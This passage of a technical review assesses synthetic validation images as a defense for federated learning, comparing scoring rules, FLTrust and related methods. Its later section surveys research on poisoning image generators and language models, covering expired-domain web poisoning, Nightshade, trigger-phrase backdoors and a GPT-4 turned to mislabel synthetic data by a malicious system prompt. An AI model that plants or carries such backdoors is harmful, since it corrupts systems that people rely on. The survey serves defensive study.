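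*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies when good performance on synthetic data guarantees good performance on real data. A guarantee is possible if the synthetic data cover everything in the real data. If no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common among real images as among generated ones, a model's error on real images is at most $M$ times its error on generated images. With $M=5$, an error of 2 percent on generated images means at most 10 percent on real ones.

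If the generator misses some kinds of image, no finite $M$ exists, and a flexible model can classify every generated image correctly while misclassifying every image the generator missed. Odunlami and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the real and generated distributions are arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other. A guarantee is still possible for models whose outputs change only gradually as the image changes, if few real images are far from the synthetic data.

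They also demonstrated the failure on 32,200 images that four generators made as counterparts to real ImageNet images. A deliberately constructed classifier had an error of at most 0.5 percent on the generated images and 99.25 percent on the real ones. Ordinarily trained models did not behave this way, and their errors on real and generated images were positively correlated.

Khan and colleagues trained 17 networks to tell real and generated images apart, and all of them did so with more than 97 percent accuracy. A malicious client could therefore, in principle, submit a model that behaves well only on images it recognizes as generated. Keeping the generator secret would make this harder, because the networks recognized only 58 to 92 percent of images from a generator that was absent from their training. The model would misbehave on the images it failed to recognize, which would lower its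 validation score.

### Does validation need realistic images?

Zafar and colleagues argue that generated validation images do not need to look realistic. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and a poisoned update moves the boundaries between them. Real images tend to cluster away from the boundaries, so a small shift may not change how any of them are classified. Generated images nearer the boundaries can reveal the shift, even if they look like noise to a person.

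This argument is partly right, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose all cats have values below $-2$, all dogs have values above 2, and the global model's boundary is at 0. An attacker moves the boundary to 1.5 and plans to continue in later rounds. Real validation images don't reveal the change yet, because the model still classifies every cat and dog correctly. A generated probe at 1 with the label "dog" already reveals it, because the model now classifies the probe as a cat.

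But an honest client could also move the boundary to 1.5 without changing its model's accuracy on real animals. The probe detects a change in the model, but not whether the change is harmful. Zafar and colleagues' perfect detection rates with nearly IID data confirm that unrealistic images can expose crude attacks, but those attacks also damage predictions on ordinary images. The results therefore do not establish that boundary probes detect anything realistic images would miss, or even that the generator produced images near the boundaries.

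Alharbi and colleagues call the same images artistic in the main text and photorealistic in the appendix, so their position on realism is unclear. The sample prompt in their appendix doesn't specify a style. They say in the main text that the generated set's "structured variability" improves detection, but they attribute the slightly better results with real CIFAR-10 images to a closer match with the clients' data. Any benefit from abstraction was therefore too small to offset the generated set's disadvantages.

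Their privacy analysis contains more evidence of a distribution gap. Alharbi and colleagues compare the embeddings (features) of the generated images with those of CIFAR-10, and then compare CIFAR-10 with 5,000 of its own images:

| Measure | Generated and real | Real and its own subset |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.0032 | 0.5714 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions) | 0.4624 | 0.0586 |
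| Mutual information | 0.0050 | 0.9998 |

In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the real and generated images also form clearly separate clusters. Alharbi and colleagues interpret this separation as evidence that the generated images do not expose private data. For validation it is a drawback, because the server tests models on images unlike those the clients hold.

The contrast is smaller than the numbers suggest, since every image in the subset also belongs to the full set. Two CIFAR-10 samples with no images in common would be a fairer baseline. The plot uses t-SNE, which preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so the space between the clusters does not measure how much the sets differ. The evidence for privacy is also weak, because two sets can differ greatly on average even if a few generated images are near-copies of real ones. Finding those copies requires comparing each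 generated image with its closest real match. The better argument for privacy is that the server generates the images without using client data.

### Balancing the classes

If a generated set contains more images of some classes than others, the server can use inverse-frequency sampling, as SD-CSFL does, to give every class the same total weight. With 1,800 truck images and 600 bird images, each bird image is three times as likely to be drawn as each truck image, and about half the sampled images are birds.

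Resampling changes the class proportions without adding variety. If the server draws a balanced sample of 2,400 images with replacement, it gets about 1,200 birds and 1,200 trucks, but only about 519 of the birds and 876 of the trucks are distinct. The sample therefore contains about 1,400 distinct images, compared with 2,400 in the original set. Generating 1,200 more birds would be better if the server has time.

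Alharbi and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced sets on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent malicious clients, using the backdoor attacks A3FL and F3BA. When client data were skewed (alpha of 0.9), the balanced set gave higher accuracy, lower attack success rates and more stable training. The researchers found no significant difference when client data were IID.

This pattern is plausible. Suppose one honest client's model is 90 percent accurate on trucks and 50 percent on birds, and another's is 50 percent accurate on trucks and 90 percent on birds. On a balanced set, both score 70 percent. On a set with three times as many trucks as birds, they score 80 and 60 percent, although neither model is better overall. With IID data, the clients' models have similar strengths, so changing the class proportions changes all their scores by similar amounts. The same reasoning applies to SD-CSFL's entropy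 score, because models tend to be less certain about classes they have rarely seen.

The size of the benefit is hard to judge because Alharbi and colleagues present the comparison as curves and do not say how unbalanced the original set was. The bird set may not have needed balancing, since it averages exactly 39 images per species. If every species has 39 images, the weights are all equal and the procedure changes nothing.

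### What equal counts leave out

A class can have enough images and still lack variety. Khan and colleagues' set has 6,000 images in each class, like CIFAR-10, but its recall is 0.263. Their prompts for birds name sparrows, pigeons, seagulls, ducks, parrots and eagles. Such a set would contain few or no owls, even if a client had thousands of owl photographs.

Classes with equal counts can also contain wrongly labelled images. Khan and colleagues found that one generator sometimes drew bulls when the prompt asked for bullfrogs. They corrected the prompts and regenerated the images, but a server that only counted labels would have recorded the bulls as bullfrogs. Quality can also vary between classes. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, which affected how well a classifier learned each class.

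Even a set with perfect images in equal numbers may not match the clients' class mix. If a model has accuracy $a_k$ on class $k$, and that class makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the validation set, its total accuracy is

$$A=\sum_k \pi_k a_k$$

Suppose 90 percent of the hospitals' scans are healthy and 10 percent show a tumor. Model A is right on 98 percent of healthy scans and 50 percent of tumors, while model B is right on 90 percent of both. On a validation set with the hospitals' proportions, A's accuracy is 93 percent and B's is 90 percent. On a balanced set, A's accuracy is 74 percent and B's is still 90 percent, so B ranks higher.

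The balanced set is arguably better here, because missing half the tumors is worse than a few false alarms. For predicting the next word on a phone, where common words matter most, the clients' own proportions may be better. To learn those proportions, the server could ask clients how many examples of each class they have, but the answers would reveal something about their data, and malicious clients could lie.

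## Do gaps between generated and real data make honest clients look malicious?

An honest client's model can work well on real images and still score badly on generated ones. Whether the server then rejects the client depends on how the other clients score on the same images.

### Three parts of a score

Let $r_i$ be the accuracy that client $i$'s model would have on a balanced set of real images, and $s_i$ its accuracy on the generated set. The difference has two parts:

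$$s_i=r_i+b+d_i$$

The shared shift $b$ is the gap for a typical client, for example the median of $s_i-r_i$ over the round. The client-specific shift $d_i$ is the rest of client $i$'s gap. The server observes only the sum $s_i = r_i + b + d_i$.

With a fixed threshold $\tau$, the server accepts client $i$ if $r_i+d_i>\tau-b$. If the generated images lower every model's accuracy by 0.30, this has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.30. Under the mean rule, $b$ cancels because it appears in both the client's score and the mean. It also cancels in percentile rules, K-means clustering and the Hampel rule. FedFG's accuracy test, which rejects clients that score below half the average, cancels only half of $b$. A shared loss of 0.30 lowers its cut-off by 0.15, so a client needs 0.15 more accuracy on real data to pass.

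This cancellation stops helping if the images are so poor that every model performs at chance. On a ten-class task, all the scores are then near 0.10, and the ranking of the clients is mostly sampling noise.

Client-specific shifts do not cancel under any of these rules, because they change the order of the scores.

### Two specialists and two attackers

Suppose a round has ten clients, eight honest and two malicious. On real images, the honest clients' models would all score 0.85 and the attackers' models 0.60. On the generated images, six of the honest models score 0.80 and the attackers' models 0.55, a drop of 0.05 each. The other two honest clients hold mostly photographs of trucks, which the generator reproduces poorly, and their models score only 0.45. The shared shift is therefore $-0.05$, and these two models have a further shift of $-0.35$.

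| Rule | Six other honest clients (0.80) | Two truck specialists (0.45) | Two attackers (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.50 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Mean score, 0.68 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

Both rules reject a quarter of the honest clients. The fixed cut-off also accepts both attackers, while the mean rule rejects them. No threshold can separate honest clients from attackers on these generated images, because the honest specialists score below the attackers. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.85 would have separated them on real images.

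If a worse generator lowers every score by another 0.35, to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.20, the fixed cut-off rejects all ten clients. The mean falls by the same amount, to 0.33, so the mean rule makes the same decisions as before.

In a balanced set with ten classes, trucks make up a tenth of the images, so even if a client's model misclassifies every badly drawn truck, its accuracy falls by at most 0.10. The rest of the 0.35 loss has to come from other classes. A model trained mostly on trucks tends to predict "truck" for images it can't classify confidently, and unclear generated images would cause this more often than photographs do.

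Training on few classes can also lower the real accuracy $r_i$. A model that predicts only two classes can score at most 0.20 on a balanced ten-class set, whether the images are generated or real. A server that rejects this client would have rejected it with real images too, so a high rejection rate among honest clients with skewed data is not by itself evidence of a distribution gap.

### How many honest updates the filters rejected

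The most detailed evidence comes from Zafar and colleagues, whose server trains its generator against the current global model. They report how many honest updates each rule accepted, including in runs without attackers. The table shows how often each rule rejected honest clients in the runs without attackers, with the global model's final accuracy in parentheses.

| Dirichlet alpha | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, mean | Fashion-MNIST, fixed | Fashion-MNIST, mean | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, mean |
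|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (0.99) | 21% (0.99) | 19% (0.89) | 26% (0.89) | 97% (0.56) | 40% (0.88) |
| 10 | 1% (0.99) | 20% (0.99) | 24% (0.89) | 28% (0.90) | 97% (0.56) | 41% (0.87) |
| 1 | 2% (0.99) | 17% (0.99) | 89% (0.87) | 38% (0.88) | 97% (0.51) | 43% (0.85) |
| 0.1 | 97% (0.62) | 39% (0.98) | 97% (0.33) | 64% (0.10) | 97% (0.29) | 43% (0.71) |

On CIFAR-10, the fixed threshold's rejection rate was the same at every level of skew. In a run without attackers, only about 60 of the 2,000 updates passed. With nearly IID data, accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.88 for plain averaging. Client-specific shifts should have been small in that setting, so the threshold was probably above the scores that honest models usually reach. Zafar and colleagues do not report the threshold or the scores, so poor images may have lowered the scores, or the threshold may have been set too high.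 The mean rule used the same kind of images and reached 0.88.

The Fashion-MNIST results also look like a shared shift in scores, at least until the skew becomes extreme. As alpha falls from 10 to 1, the fixed threshold's rejection rate rises from 24 to 89 percent, while the mean rule's rises from 28 to 38 percent. Clients with more skewed data move further from the global model during local training. Their scores mostly measure agreement with that model, so the scores should all fall together.

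The jump barely lowered accuracy. At an alpha of 1, the server rejected nearly nine in ten honest updates, but the model still reached 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for plain averaging. The roughly 220 updates remaining over the whole run were apparently enough for the model to learn all ten classes.

At an alpha of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, the mean rule rejected 64 percent of honest updates and reached an accuracy of only 0.10, compared with 0.85 for plain averaging. Which updates a rule rejects probably matters more than how many, because the fixed threshold rejected far more and still reached 0.33. If the accepted clients mostly hold the same few classes, each round pushes the global model further towards those classes, and the next generator learns from that model.

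The mean rule ended at 0.10 in 12 of the 13 Fashion-MNIST settings at this level of skew (one without an attack and 12 with). It ended at 0.55 in the other, where 20 percent of clients sent random noise. The cluster rule ended at 0.10 in nine settings, including the one without attackers, where it rejected 74 percent of honest updates. In two settings with inner product manipulation it reached 0.83, close to what plain averaging achieves with no attackers.

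Results on CIFAR-10 were much better at the same alpha. Without attackers, the mean rule rejected 43 percent of honest updates but still reached 0.71, slightly better than plain averaging at 0.69. The cluster rule reached 0.73. With attackers, the mean rule stayed between 0.62 and 0.70 in 11 of 12 settings and fell to 0.41 in the other, where 30 percent of clients flipped the signs of their updates. Plain averaging fell to 0.13 or lower in nine of the 12. On this benchmark, the filter's benefit clearly outweighed the harm from rejecting honest updates.

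The MNIST results are also mostly favorable. Without attackers, the mean rule's accuracy was 0.01 lower than plain averaging's. Its accuracy stayed at 0.91 or higher under every attack except label flipping by 30 percent of clients, where it fell to 0.11. The geometric median, which needs no validation data, reached 0.98 in that setting.

### The claim of preserved accuracy

In Zafar and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST results, accuracy without attackers falls from 0.85 to 0.10. This contradicts their claim that their methods achieve competitive accuracy without attackers on all three benchmarks, with IID data and at an alpha of 0.1, and their conclusion that robustness is "not attained at the expense of benign performance." The mean rule also accepted only 36 percent of honest updates on Fashion-MNIST, although they say that the filters keep accepting honest updates at a high rate on skewed data.

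They acknowledge that the mean rule always removes some updates, but describe the harm as slight when there are no attackers. A rejection rate of 40 percent on nearly IID CIFAR-10 data is not slight, even though accuracy hardly fell. They add that the fixed and cluster rules are less affected, but on skewed Fashion-MNIST data both rejected more honest updates than the mean rule did.

The experiments did not isolate why the filters failed there. The generated images may have been unlike the clients' data, but the skew is also severe. At an alpha of 0.1, two images drawn at random from the same client belong to the same class about 55 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the classes are evenly spread. Many honest models would probably score poorly on a balanced set of real images as well. Skew cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the mean rule reached 0.98 on MNIST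 with the same alpha, network and image size.

A control run would help separate these causes. The server could score the same models on 200 real test images, twenty per class, and apply the same rule. The skew or the rule would be responsible if about 64 percent of honest updates were still rejected, and the generated images would be responsible if far fewer were. SD-CSFL's comparison with real CIFAR-10 images cannot separate the causes, because its percentile band rejects about 60 percent of clients whatever the images look like.

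### Attackers make honest clients look better

With nearly IID data on CIFAR-10, the mean rule rejected 40 percent of honest updates when nobody attacked. The rate fell to 17 percent when 10 percent of clients were malicious, about 8 percent when 20 percent were, and 4 percent when 30 percent were. The honest clients had not changed, but attackers with very low scores pulled down the mean, so more honest clients ended up above it.

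A rough calculation supports this explanation. When 10 percent of clients are malicious, about a third of rounds contain no attacker. If the server rejects four of ten honest clients in those rounds and none in the others, it rejects about 15 percent of honest updates overall, which is close to the reported 17 percent.

A test that includes attackers in most rounds can therefore understate how often a relative rule will reject honest clients in use. Most real federations presumably have few attackers or none, so their honest clients would face the rejection rate measured without an attack. A fixed threshold does not have this bias, because one client's score does not affect the decision about another.

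### Real trusted data that do not match

A trusted set of only real images can also mislead the server. In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 trusted examples, increasing the share drawn from a single class. The table shows the global model's error without attackers. The clients' data were skewed ($q=0.5$) in every column except the first, and the last column is for the tissue images.

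| Share of trusted set from one class | MNIST, even data | MNIST, skewed data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

When one class makes up 60 percent of the trusted images, the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 share 40 images, about four each, and the error is only 0.03 higher than with equal classes. At 80 percent, they have about two each, and the model does no better than guessing. When all the trusted images come from one class, the error on MNIST is 0.34 with evenly spread client data and 0.80 with skewed client data, so the two kinds of mismatch compound each other.

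These errors do not measure how many honest clients FLTrust excluded. A reference update computed mostly on one class could point more than 90 degrees away from an honest client's update, and FLTrust would then give that client's update no weight. Alternatively, the model may soon fit the few kinds of image in the trusted set. The reference update would then become very short, and FLTrust would shrink every client's update to the same length, so training would stall even if FLTrust excluded no clients.

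As the trusted set became more skewed toward one class, FLTrust's protection against attacks weakened sooner than its accuracy without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 60 percent of the trusted set from one class, the error was 0.21 without an attack and 0.68 under an attack designed to defeat FLTrust.

This experiment varied class proportions, which a server with a conditional generator can largely control by requesting equal numbers. The appearance of the images is harder to control. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, tested both kinds of mismatch with real CIFAR-10 images. Their main subject is compressing the clients' gradients, but the method, Grad-BANT, also scores each gradient against one computed on trusted images. Leaving out the compression, client $i$'s score is

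$$\theta_i=\langle g_0,g_i\rangle-\frac{L\gamma}{2}\|g_i\|^2$$

Here $g_0$ is the trusted gradient, $g_i$ the client's, $\gamma$ the step size and $L$ a bound on how quickly the gradient changes. The second term penalizes long gradients. The server leaves out clients whose score is zero or negative and bases the others' weights on their scores in this and earlier rounds.

In the mismatch tests, six of ten clients flipped their labels, and training lasted 100 rounds. Every trusted set had 1,500 images.

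| Trusted set | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Rounds to reach 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | 0.840 | 0.835 | 22 |
| Grayscale | 0.831 | 0.831 | 28 |
| Strongly augmented | 0.761 | 0.761 | 63 |
| 5 of 10 classes | 0.828 | 0.636 | 23 |
| 2 of 10 classes | 0.160 | 0.102 | Never |

Removing all color from the trusted images was nearly harmless. Strong augmentation, which randomly distorts images, slowed training considerably, but the model kept learning. Missing classes were more dangerous. These results are encouraging for generated data, because a general image generator can usually produce every class on request, even if its style is wrong.

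The final accuracy with five classes should be read with some caution, because final accuracy also dropped when no class was missing. Trusted sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 images with all ten classes each reached a best accuracy of about 0.84 but ended at 0.683, 0.674 and 0.622. The exact values are also uncertain, because the best accuracy for the 1,500-image set is 0.913 in the paper's text and 0.840 in its table.

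The tests measured accuracy and did not count rejected honest clients. The clients also had IID data, so a mismatched trusted set should have affected the four honest clients similarly. The experiment therefore tested a shared shift and largely left out client-specific ones. In a separate experiment without attackers, Shestakov and colleagues made the clients' data more skewed, and accuracy fell from 0.910 with IID data to 0.842 at an alpha of 0.2. They do not report accuracy for plain averaging at the same skew, so it is unknown how much of that loss the filter caused.

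Their convergence theorem describes the cost of a mismatch more generally. For a given setting of the model's parameters, let $G$ be the length of the honest clients' average gradient and $E$ the distance between that gradient and the trusted one. The theorem assumes that, for every setting,

$$E^2\le\eta_0+\eta_1G^2,\qquad \eta_1<1$$

The first term, $\eta_0$, allows for a trusted gradient that still pulls the model somewhere when the honest clients' average gradient is already zero. Without compression, the upper bound on the average squared gradient then contains the term

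$$\frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1}$$

More rounds of training do not reduce this term. It equals $4\eta_0$ when $\eta_1=0.5$ and $20\eta_0$ when $\eta_1=0.9$. Because this is an upper bound, the actual harm may be much smaller, as the grayscale result suggests. A server with only generated images could not calculate the term, since both constants depend on the honest clients' real data.

### Relative cut-offs and per-class scores

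The easiest remedy is to replace the fixed cut-off with a relative one, which recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. When attacks are rare, the Hampel rule, applied to unusually low scores, would accept most of the honest clients that the mean rule rejects. It would probably still reject the two clients that specialize in trucks, because their scores are far below the rest.

The server can also score each class separately. If nearly every client fails on the generated trucks, the images are probably the problem, and the server can leave them out. It could also score each client by the median of its ten class accuracies. A client with an accuracy of 0.90 on nine classes and zero on the tenth has a mean of 0.81 but a median of 0.90, so one badly generated class cannot get the client rejected.

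But an attacker who damages only one class benefits in the same way. Scores for single classes are also noisier, with a standard error of about 0.07 for 20 images at a true accuracy of 0.90. This remedy also wouldn't help the specialists in the example, because they lose most of their accuracy on classes other than trucks. The server might detect that nearly all their wrong answers are "truck", but an attacker who wants the model to classify everything as a truck would produce the same pattern.

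### Soft weights and corrected updates

A server can reduce the weight of low-scoring clients instead of rejecting them. In the worked example, weights proportional to the scores would give the two specialists 13 percent of the total weight and the two attackers 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for each pair under equal weighting. A steeper formula would reduce both shares, but the attackers would still have more weight than the specialists. The server would also have to limit the length of each update, as FLTrust does.

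Accuracy can fall abruptly when the trusted data are wrong, even with soft weights. FLTrust uses soft weights, and its CIFAR-10 error jumped from 0.21 to 0.90 between one level of imbalance and the next. Soft weights can also lower accuracy when there are no attackers. Shestakov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.77 for FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with no attack, compared with 0.92 for plain averaging. Cao and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.02. The two studies used different networks, numbers of clients and training settings, so the larger gap may not come from the trusted set.

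Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, argue that trust scores can suppress honest updates that differ only because the clients' data differ. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every update but pulls it towards a trusted reference. If $\hat g_i$ is the client's update rescaled to the length of the reference $g_0$, and $\cos_i$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the server uses

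$$v_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,\hat g_i+\lambda_i\,g_0,\qquad \lambda_i=c\,(1-\cos_i)$$

where $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Let the reference be $(1,0)$ and an honest client's rescaled update $(-0.5,\,0.87)$, at an angle of 120 degrees. FLTrust would give it a weight of zero. With $c=0.5$, BR-DRAG turns it into $(0.63,\,0.22)$, which keeps some of what the client learned about the second parameter.

With $c=1$, the result is $(1.75,\,-0.43)$, so the server reverses the direction of the honest client's change to the second parameter. This happens to every update more than 90 degrees from the reference when $c=1$, and to none when $c$ is 0.5 or less.

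BR-DRAG was designed for a vetted set of real examples, 3,000 by default. With generated examples, any error in the reference would enter every client's update, including those that a filter would have accepted unchanged. The convergence proof also assumes that honest updates, taken together, do not point against the reference. A large enough gap between the generated and real data distributions could violate that assumption.

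### Calibrating on known honest clients

Sometimes the server knows that a few clients are honest, perhaps because its own staff run them. Their scores on the generated images show how low an honest model can score, so the server can use them to set the threshold. If these clients are representative, the threshold accounts for the shift that all clients share and the usual spread of client-specific shifts, and attackers cannot move it.

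Suppose the server knows that five clients are honest and rejects any client that scores below all five. If the other honest clients are exchangeable with these five, each has at most a one-in-six chance of rejection. But if a quarter of honest clients are truck specialists, five chosen at random will include none about 24 percent of the time. In the worked example, the lowest of the five scores would then be 0.80, and the server would reject the attackers and both specialists. If the five include a specialist, the cut-off drops to 0.45 and every client passes, including the attackers.

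Calibration therefore cannot separate clients whose scores are in the wrong order. However, the server could improve the images themselves by running the models from known honest clients on every generated image and discarding any image that most of the models do not classify as the requested class. This would remove many badly drawn trucks and mislabeled images before they affect any client's score, without requiring clients to share more data. The models would have to come from clients who hold real examples of each class. Otherwise, the server might discard good images of a class that none of the models has learned.

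## Can a generator trained on web data carry poisoning into the validation set?

A malicious client can upload a poisoned decoder, but it cannot change a pretrained image generator that the server already has. However, someone who publishes images on the web might have influenced that generator through its training data. Suppose a server needs labeled pictures of cats and dogs. An attacker alters images on some web pages, and a developer collects those pages into a training set. The generator learns from them to produce images of dogs for some prompts that say "cat". The server later prompts it for cats, stores a few dog images under the label "cat", and lowers the score of every client whose model recognizes them as dogs.

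Researchers have tested each step of this path, mostly for other purposes, but none have traced the effect of an altered web page through to a filter that scores federated clients.

### Getting altered images into a training set

Developers often share a web-scale image dataset as a list of URLs and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then, an image may have changed since the curators saw it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit this by buying expired domains on the list and serving different images to later downloaders. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker can change only the images, because the captions are stored in the list itself.

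They also describe a way to poison sources such as Wikipedia, which developers usually download as periodic snapshots. A malicious edit that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, only 0.00025 percent of the set, and used it to train a CLIP model, which matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of attempts. This shows that poisoned web images can affect a trained model, but CLIP does not generate images, so the result may not apply to generators.

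The study found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M or on an older collection, CC-3M. Six of the ten collections in the study now follow its recommendation to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every image, and the most popular download tool can check these hashes. The paper's table lists hashes for only two of the ten, perhaps because it describes the situation before the change. Three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

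Checking images against their hashes also has limits. About 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed within nine months of its release, and none of the cases that Carlini and colleagues sampled looked malicious. A strict hash check would discard all of those images. It would also accept an image that someone altered before the curators first saw it.

The attacker has to poison the web data before the generator finishes training. A server's existing copy of Stable Diffusion 2, which Alharbi and colleagues used for SD-CSFL, does not change when web pages change, so an attack that starts today cannot affect it. Newer generators are more exposed, as are older ones that a company keeps updating with new images.

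### How many samples a generator needs

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes text-to-image models draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word. These models learn from hundreds of millions of images, but few of the images relate to any one word, and the attacker has to outweigh only those few. For example, about 0.1 percent of captions mention a dog, and most nouns appear in less than 0.04 percent.

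The simple version of the attack pairs pictures of one thing with captions for another. In the optimized version, each picture looks right to a person, but small changes make the model process it as something else. Shan and colleagues attacked 121 objects and styles and counted how often the generated images failed to show what the prompt asked for.

| Attack | Generator | Poisoned samples | Wrong images |
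|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Trained from scratch on 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (people) |
| Simple | Trained from scratch on 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (people) |
| Simple | Pretrained, then updated on 100,000 pairs | 750 | 85% |
| Optimized | Both kinds | 50 | 70–80% |
| Optimized | Both kinds | 200 | More than 84% |

So few samples can poison a pretrained model because the update is small. Fifty samples are 0.05 percent of an update with 100,000 new pairs, but a much smaller share of all the data the model has seen. When Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the word, at about 2 percent. The pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 related images per word. If the 2 percent ratio holds at that scale, poisoning one word during the original training would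 take about 20,000 samples. This estimate extrapolates from a much smaller model, but it suggests that updates are the easier target.

Language models may need far fewer poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

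The two studies seem to disagree about whether a larger training set protects a model. A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. By contrast, clean pictures of dogs do counteract poisoned data that teaches a model something false about dogs.

The 250 documents are less alarming for a server that generates validation data, because a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase does nothing unless the server's prompt contains that phrase. A server that asks for 20 complaints about a product has no reason to include it. An attacker who wants to affect ordinary prompts has to overcome the influence of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

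### Does the error appear in the generated images?

*Nightshade* measured the success rates in the table on generated images, so they already show that poisoning can carry into a generated validation set. The effect also spreads to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the images for "dragon", so a server could find errors in classes that nobody attacked.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, blended a small logo into training images without mentioning it in the captions. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, then drew the logo for prompts that did not ask for it. When every image in the fine-tuning set had the logo, 45 percent of generated images in one collection had it too. With a quarter of the set poisoned, the share was 10.5 percent. An attacker could not poison anywhere near these proportions of the web, but they are realistic for a small collection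 shared for fine-tuning. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the set put it in 48.5 percent of the generated images.

Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned a second model on images from the poisoned one, and the second model drew the logo too. A server can therefore inherit a flaw from a generator whose developer never used the altered images. Measuring average quality would not reveal the flaw, since the score for how well images match their prompts was 0.313 with the poison and 0.314 without.

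### Tampered weights

An attacker can offer the server a generator that is already corrupt instead of poisoning web data. Many text-to-image models are free to download, as are thousands of versions that other people have fine-tuned. An attacker who controls the weights does not need poisoned images to outweigh the clean ones in someone else's training set, and can check the result before publishing it. Jang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used this kind of access to make diffusion models produce chosen pictures, unsafe content or advertising.

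A server can compare the checksum of a downloaded file with the one on the publisher's page. A match means that nobody changed the file in transit, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. The original release from a known developer is therefore safer than an anonymous variant. For hospitals, however, a variant fine-tuned on tissue samples may be the only generator that produces usable images.

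### Poisoned synthetic data in federated training

*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this second route. It assumes that the server obtains a language model from an open source after an attacker has compromised it. The experiments compromised GPT-4 through a malicious system prompt, which is text the model receives before any request, and not through corrupt weights or web data. The prompt told GPT-4 to add a trigger to some examples and label them wrongly. For images, GPT-4 wrote prompts for the image generator Dall-E and labelled dogs playing with a tennis ball "cat".

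The server trained the first global model on 10,000 synthetic examples, and the clients then trained it on clean data for 50 rounds. After that, the attack success rate was 94 to 99.8 percent on two text tasks, and 74 or 79 percent on CIFAR-10, depending on how the clients' data were distributed. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 4 points lower than without the attack.

Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, applied the idea to clients with different network architectures. Such clients cannot average their parameters, so they train on a shared synthetic set and then repeatedly align their predictions on it, which refreshes the backdoor. When 20 percent of the images in every class except the target carried a trigger, the attack succeeded 84 percent of the time on skewed CIFAR-10 data with 50 clients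 and 87 percent with five. When only 5 percent carried a trigger, it still succeeded around 75 percent of the time in a test with IID data. On skewed news data with five clients, however, it succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

Defenses that look for unusual client updates do little against this. Bi and Li measured an attack success rate of 93 percent on IID CIFAR-10 data with ten clients, and Krum left it at 93 percent. All the clients start from the same poisoned model, so none of them stands out. Bi and Li's limits on internal activations reduced the rate to 5 percent. (They write that the undefended attack exceeded 90 percent in every setting, but their tables range from 82 to 96 percent.)

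All three studies use the synthetic data in training the global model or the clients' own models. A validation set only helps the server decide which updates to accept, so poisoned items in it cannot plant a backdoor by themselves. If every client is honest, the poisoned items lower all the scores by a similar amount, and a relative threshold cancels out the drop. The attack success rates above are therefore weak evidence of what a poisoned validation set would do.

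FLTrust is an exception because its server trains on the trusted examples to compute the reference update. If those examples came from a compromised generator, the reference update could point partly towards the backdoor, and the server would then give less weight to honest updates because they point in a different direction.

### How many bad items flip the ranking

A filter that scores accuracy needs surprisingly few bad items to go wrong. Let honest models score 0.80 on clean items and backdoored models 0.78. A share $f$ of the validation set shows the attacker's trigger and has the attacker's label. The backdoored models give that label to 95 percent of these items, and the honest models never do. The scores are

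$$s_{\text{honest}}=0.80\,(1-f),\qquad s_{\text{backdoored}}=0.78\,(1-f)+0.95f$$

The backdoored models rank higher once

$$f>\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.95}\approx 2.1\%$$

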